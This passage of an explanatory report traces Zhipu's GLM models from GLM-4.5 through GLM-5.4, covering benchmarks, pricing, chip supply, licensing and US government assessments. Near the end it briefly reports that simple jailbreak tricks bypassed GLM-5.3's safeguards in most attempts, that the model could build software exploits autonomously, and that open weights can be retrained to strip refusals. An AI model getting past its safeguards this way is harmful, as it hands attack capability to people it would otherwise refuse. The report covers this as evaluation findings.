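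In a separate test of ordinary chat, human evaluators saw the models' answers to 660 prompts in random order and scored each one from 0 to 10. GLM-4.5 averaged 8.66 in English, barely ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 at 8.62. Its lead was wider in Chinese (8.37 to 8.05) and in other languages (8.49 to 8.27). Zhipu also wrote a set of new logic problems so that they could not already be in the models' training data. On these, GLM-4.5 scored 62.0 and DeepSeek 62.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 65.8.

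### The safety test

Zhipu reported only one safety test, SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 (both 90.5) and GPT-4.1 (89.7), and well above DeepSeek-R1-0528 (83.5). Its weakest category was unfairness and bias, at 77.4, though most rivals scored lower.

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise the safe answer, but not whether it would refuse to write malicious code or how it would behave with access to a terminal or a customer database. This omission is serious for a model that Zhipu built for agent work, and more so because the weights are open and users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

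### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis has run several of the same reasoning tests itself. Its *GLM-4.5-Air* page gives the results for the smaller model, and Design for Online's *Z.ai*, a page on a model-comparison site, repeats Artificial Analysis' results for GLM-4.5.

| Test | GLM-4.5, Zhipu | GLM-4.5, Artificial Analysis | Air, Zhipu | Air, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
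| GPQA | 79.1 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
| HLE | 14.4 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 72.9 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 89.4 | – |
| SciCode | 41.7 | 34.8 | 37.3 | – |

Seven of the eight outside scores are lower than Zhipu's, but most are within four points. Some of the difference may come from how the tests were run. On HLE, for example, Zhipu used only the questions without images and had GPT-4o judge the answers, and a stricter judge would give lower scores. The seven-point gap on SciCode is harder to explain. Using all five outside scores in Zhipu's 12-test average would lower GLM-4.5's average only from 63.2 to 62.1, which would still be above Claude Opus 4's if Opus's scores stayed the same.

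There is less outside evidence on agent work, and it is harder to compare with Zhipu's results. Artificial Analysis measured 22% for GLM-4.5 and 20.5% for Air on Terminal-Bench Hard, while Zhipu reported 37.5% and 30.0% on an easier selection of tasks. Air also scored 46.5% on the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, a successor to TAU-bench, far below the 69% it averaged in Zhipu's retail and airline tests. This drop suggests that Air's skill in customer service carried over poorly to a new setting, but it does not show that Zhipu's figure was wrong, because the tasks and the simulated customer both differ.

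LMArena, later renamed Arena, ranks models by user preference. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. GLM-4.5 and Air joined its main text ranking on 4 August 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In an October 2025 snapshot of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, GLM-4.5 shared 18th place and Air was 55th. The open models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 shared 11th place. Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place, although it had a lower average score than Air on Zhipu's 12 tests.

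GLM-4.5 did much better in LMArena's separate ranking for building web pages. Its rating of 1,380 was almost the same as Claude Opus 4's 1,384, and Air followed with 1,368. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after GLM-4.5, led with 1,476. The 96-point gap means that users would prefer GPT-5's page to GLM-4.5's about 63% of the time. The contrast between the two rankings fits Zhipu's own results, in which GLM-4.5 was stronger at coding and tool use than at general knowledge.

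### The price

At launch, PYMNTS's *Z.ai Says New AI Model Costs Less to Use Than DeepSeek* (2025), citing a CNBC interview, reported that GLM-4.5 cost $0.11 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Design for Online lists higher prices, $0.60 for input and $2.20 for output, which are the standard rates of Zhipu's international service.

The lower figures are almost certainly Zhipu's advertised prices in China, converted to dollars. A launch article by 扬帆出海, a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad, gives 0.8 yuan for input and 2 yuan for output, or $0.11 and $0.28. The international service also charges $0.11 for cached input, meaning text it has recently processed and can reuse. The match appears to be a coincidence, since a discount on cached input would not explain the output price.

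Even in China, the advertised price was probably not the normal rate for the full model. Some Chinese listings give the price as "as low as" 0.8 yuan. Alibaba Cloud charges 0.8 yuan in its Beijing region for input to GLM-4.5-Air, and only for requests of up to 32,000 tokens. It charges 6 yuan for Air's output, so the advertised 2 yuan may have been a promotion or a rate for very short answers. Most likely, the press mistook the lowest price in the GLM-4.5 family for the price of its largest model.

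| Service and model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports, "GLM-4.5" | $0.11 | – | $0.28 |
| Zhipu international, GLM-4.5 | $0.60 | $0.11 | $2.20 |
| Zhipu international, GLM-4.5-Air | $0.20 | $0.03 | $1.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, GLM-4.5-Air | about $0.11 | – | about $0.84 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | $0.55 | $0.14 | $2.19 |

The comparison with DeepSeek was not like for like either. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GLM-4.5's input price was three cents below DeepSeek R1's, and its output price just over a tenth of R1's. The implied R1 input price of $0.14 was DeepSeek's rate for cached text, while new text cost $0.55. At standard international rates, GLM-4.5 cost slightly more than R1 for both new input and output. It was cheaper only for cached input, which can matter for agents because they resend much of the same text at every step.

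EMARKETER's *China's efficient GLM-4.5 AI model shows high performance doesn't need high cost* described GLM-4.5 as 136 times cheaper than Claude 3 Opus on input and 268 times cheaper on output. This comparison is even less useful, because Claude 3 Opus was by then more than a year old and had been one of the most expensive models on the market. At GLM-4.5's international rates, the ratios fall to about 25 and 34, which is still a large saving.

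Anyone with suitable hardware can offer the open models and charge more or less than Zhipu's list price. The median price for Air among the outside services that Artificial Analysis tracks is $0.17 for input and $0.98 for output, slightly below Zhipu's own.

### Standing in late 2026

By late 2026 GLM-4.5 was far behind the leading models. On 22 November Arena (2026) ranked it 159th of 427 models for text, with Air 206th and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. Its 2025 rivals had also fallen, with o3 at 119th, Claude Opus 4 at 153rd and Grok 4 at 160th. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-4.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* marks GLM-4.5 as deprecated and recommends a newer model. Zhipu's July 2025 estimate of 67.7 on the Artificial Analysis index is not comparable with current scores. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the company later replaced some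 of the index's easier tests with harder ones, and that the best model on the new version, GPT-5.2, scored 51.

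## Reception abroad, chip supply and later models, July 2025 to December 2026

Western news outlets introduced GLM-4.5 mainly as a cheaper alternative to DeepSeek, and CNBC, PYMNTS and eWeek all named DeepSeek in their headlines. Six months earlier, DeepSeek's R1 model had wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, but GLM-4.5 caused no similar shock.

By then, strong free models from China were no longer a surprise. On 30 July, Willison (2025) listed nine that had come out that month, six from Alibaba, two from Zhipu and one from Moonshot AI. He thought it undeniable that the best open-weight models now came from Chinese labs, and wrote that they had "positively smoked" those of Mistral, Google and Meta.

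### Developers and OpenAI

Willison based his opinion partly on running GLM-4.5-Air on his own two-and-a-half-year-old laptop. The developer Ivan Fioravanti had compressed the model by storing each parameter in about three bits instead of the usual sixteen. That shrinks the 106-billion-parameter model to roughly 40 GB, and Willison found that it ran in 48 GB of memory. He had it write the game Space Invaders in JavaScript and was "really impressed". Fioravanti also ran a four-bit version on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. The cheapest desktop Mac with that much memory then cost about $3,500.

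Willison also questioned whether Zhipu had deliberately left Meta and Mistral out of its comparison, and he regarded tool calling and a 128,000-token limit as the least a 2025 model should offer. He gave both models his usual informal test, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle. GLM-4.5 produced a recognisable bird with its wings on the handlebars. Air's drawing was so inaccurate that Claude, which Willison used to caption the pictures, described it as a snowman.

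OpenAI released its own open-weight models on 5 August, a week after GLM-4.5. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that one factor in the decision was that the world would otherwise build mostly on Chinese open models. His statement is good evidence that Chinese labs as a group influenced OpenAI, but not that GLM-4.5 did, since he had announced the plan in March. Willison guessed that OpenAI had delayed the release because it wanted to beat the Chinese models clearly. If he was right, GLM-4.5 may have affected the timing.

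### Use outside China

INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025 by Prime Intellect of San Francisco, is the clearest case of a Western company building on GLM-4.5. Prime Intellect started from the base version of GLM-4.5-Air and trained it further on its own worked examples and with reinforcement learning, using 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

American companies also host the models. The chipmaker Nvidia offers a later, smaller model in its software catalogue, whose page *GLM-5.3 Flash* lists the MIT License. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock added GLM-5.3 in October 2026 and pays Zhipu a share based on use, according to a headline listed with 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The Entity List does not forbid such payments. Through them, an American company now earns money for Zhipu, while people who download the weights don't have to pay Zhipu.

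Zhipu's main product for foreign programmers is the GLM Coding Plan, a monthly subscription that it launched in September 2025 at a much lower price than Anthropic's. Subscribers can use GLM inside rival tools such as Claude Code. In November 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that Zhipu's overseas users had increased tenfold, though the increase is hard to judge without the starting number, which may have been small. A year later Zhipu counted more than 10 million developers on its platform worldwide, including those in China and probably many with inactive accounts.

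In August 2026, Zhipu anonymously put GLM-5.3-Flash on two Western platforms, OpenRouter and OpenCode, under the name Ox Alpha. Users liked it and speculated for days about its origin, according to *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Some guessed that it came from xAI or was a version of Google's Gemini. Their interest could not have depended on Zhipu's reputation, although it may have depended partly on the model being free to use at the time.

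### Computing power after the listing

Zhang Peng told CNBC in July 2025 that Zhipu had enough chips for the time being and did not need to buy more. He did not say which chips it had or where they were. The statement is plausible because Zhipu could keep using hardware it had bought before the listing and rent capacity from others. But Zhipu also had a motive to say this, since it had little lawful way to buy American chips.

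Zhipu then adapted its models to Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it announced that GLM models were compatible with Huawei's Ascend processors. GLM-4.6, released in late September, ran on chips from Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, with its parameters stored in a mixture of eight-bit and four-bit numbers. It also ran in eight-bit form on chips from Moore Threads, another Chinese company.

These announcements concern running a finished model, which is much easier than training one. A single request needs only a handful of chips, and if one fails, the operator can send the request elsewhere. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks and constantly exchanging updates to the weights, and one faulty chip or piece of software can stop them all.

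| Model | Running on Chinese chips | Training on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Huawei | None documented |
| GLM-4.6 | Cambricon, Moore Threads | None documented |
| GLM-Image | Huawei | Huawei, according to Zhipu |
| GLM-5 | Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads | Unconfirmed at release |
| GLM-5.3 | Huawei | None documented |

The exception is GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026, which Zhipu said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. But GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's main language models, so it doesn't show that Zhipu can train a model at the scale of GLM-5 on Huawei chips.

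Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, described it as compatible with Huawei chips. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reported that Zhipu had confirmed that GLM-5 runs on Chinese chips but had not officially confirmed what hardware it was trained on. Some readers took descriptions like CNAS's to mean that Zhipu had trained the model on Huawei chips.

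According to SemiAnalysis, which tracks AI hardware, GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 55% more than GLM-4.5 needed half a year earlier. Whatever chips Zhipu used, its training runs kept growing after the listing, though they might have grown faster without it.

### The share listing and the February shortage

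Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, before any other major Chinese developer of large language models, and raised about $560 million. According to its prospectus, it had lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan. Despite this loss and the company's place on the US Entity List, investors valued it at about $62 billion by August 2026, some 23 times its valuation in December 2024.

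Zhipu ran short of computing power a few weeks after its listing. In late February, soon after the release of GLM-5, users complained about the service. Zhipu restricted new sign-ups and publicly appealed for support, and its shares fell by 23%. On 7 April it raised the price of access to its models by 10%.

The shortage is the best public evidence that Zhipu lacked chips, but it does not show how much the Entity List was to blame. Demand had jumped with a popular new model. American companies with free access to Nvidia hardware also rationed their services, and Anthropic had announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers the day GLM-4.5 came out. Still, an unlisted company with $560 million in new money could have ordered more Nvidia chips within the general controls on China, while Zhipu would have needed a licence for every one.

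The shortage mainly affected Zhipu's ability to run its models for customers. Zhipu had already adapted its models to Chinese chips for this purpose, so either it could not get enough of those chips or they were too slow. Customers who downloaded the weights and ran them elsewhere were unaffected.

### From the MIT License to a security review

Zhipu kept the MIT License from GLM-4.5 through GLM-5.2, but it began to sell access to a model before publishing the weights.

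| Model | First available | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | At release | MIT |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | At release | MIT |
| GLM-5.1 | Late March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | At release | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | Zhipu's own |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Not by 2 December 2026 | – |

Zhipu said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to later training. It says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as Zhipu increased that training.

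The weights came with a new licence, which noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology company, describes as almost word for word the MIT License plus one condition. A company that lets others run or retrain the model, and that together with its affiliates takes in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, must pass Zhipu's security review before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers. Products that merely contain the model are exempt, as are services that pass requests on to another host.

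For nearly everyone else, the licence works like the MIT License, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are well above the threshold. The condition also means that GLM-5.3 does not meet the usual definition of open-source software. Brand and Lambert note that the English text does not define "affiliates", which leaves some companies unsure whether the condition applies to them. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash kept the plain MIT License. By 2 September users had downloaded it 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model, though its smaller size probably explains more of the difference than its licence.

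The threshold fits a commercial motive better than the safety motive the wording suggests. A small hosting company with careless controls could help hackers as much as a large one, but the condition doesn't apply to it. The condition does give Zhipu bargaining power over the few companies big enough to take its customers. Other Chinese developers have gone further. Brand and Lambert report that Moonshot AI requires companies that host or retrain its Kimi K3 to sign a commercial agreement, while Google and Meta have switched to a standard open licence. In July 2025 Willison had found only one awkward licence among the new Chinese models.

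An American host might also need an export licence for the review if Zhipu asked for unpublished technical details of the host's systems, because sharing them might count as releasing technology to a listed company. Neither government has said how it would treat such a review.

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, first to Coding Plan subscribers. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that the model accepts images and up to a million tokens of text. GLM-5.4 is Zhipu's first flagship model with a "Loop Transformer", which passes each token through the same group of layers several times. This adds computation per token without adding weights to store in memory.

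Zhipu says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion. The Korean journalist 송 (2026) noted in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* that the only figures available at launch were for a model with 30 billion parameters.

At launch, Zhipu promised to offer GLM-5.4 through its API after finishing a safety assessment, and to publish the weights in what 第一财经 reported as a "responsible" way. It opened the API on 2 December at the same price as the previous model, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). By then, nine days after launch, Zhipu had not published the weights or given a date for them. This was not yet a break with its past practice, since it had published GLM-5.3's weights 11 days after that model's launch.

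### Washington's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the later models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI called the model's safeguards and security "mixed".

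On 17 September, CAISI published a second assessment, of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and judged it the strongest open-weight model at hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported this finding along with Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help, as could Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of this ability. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

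Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer. But CAISI's finding supports the claim about ability, and Zhipu itself thought the model risky enough to delay. The comparison of safeguards understates the difference, since users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

How GLM-5.3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in software, Zhipu reports a score of 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). On ExploitGym, which tests the harder task of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks with the longer time allowance. That is more than three times as many as GLM-5.2 but far fewer than Fable 5 (247) or GPT-5.6 Sol (293). The gap is approximate because, as noze points out, Zhipu did not itself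 run the two American models on ExploitGym. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

### The House report and the case for using Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared this use to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to set aside $5 billion to remove. They argued that models are harder to trace than equipment because users can download, change and rename them.

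The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as hacking. They based this on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Barry's estimate suggests that they overstated how far Chinese models had caught up in hacking overall, though a month or two makes little difference to a company that has to fix its software before an attack.

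The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers Airbnb in the most detail. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States, and one of these models handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb's case is therefore good evidence that these models are useful to American businesses, but not that those businesses depend on Zhipu.

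Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including building up American open models, requiring companies to list the AI models inside their products, and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A bill that had already advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

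None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment, but others have argued for such use. An article in the Miami Herald argued that a company running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware has no reason to fear a future export order, a price rise or a failure at someone else's data centre. The company must still pay engineers to run the model, and if it uses Zhipu's cloud service instead, much of the dependence returns. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help both people who defend computer systems and people who attack them. The chairmen concede that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model matches them at the price.

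Running a model locally addresses concerns about sending data to China or losing access. It does less to address the chairmen's other concern, that a model may have hidden weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Neither local use nor a ban on federal contractors using such models would stop criminals from downloading GLM-5.3.

Zhipu was still on the Entity List when the report came out. The chairmen devoted an annex to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, but the January 2025 rule that listed the company had not named any military body.
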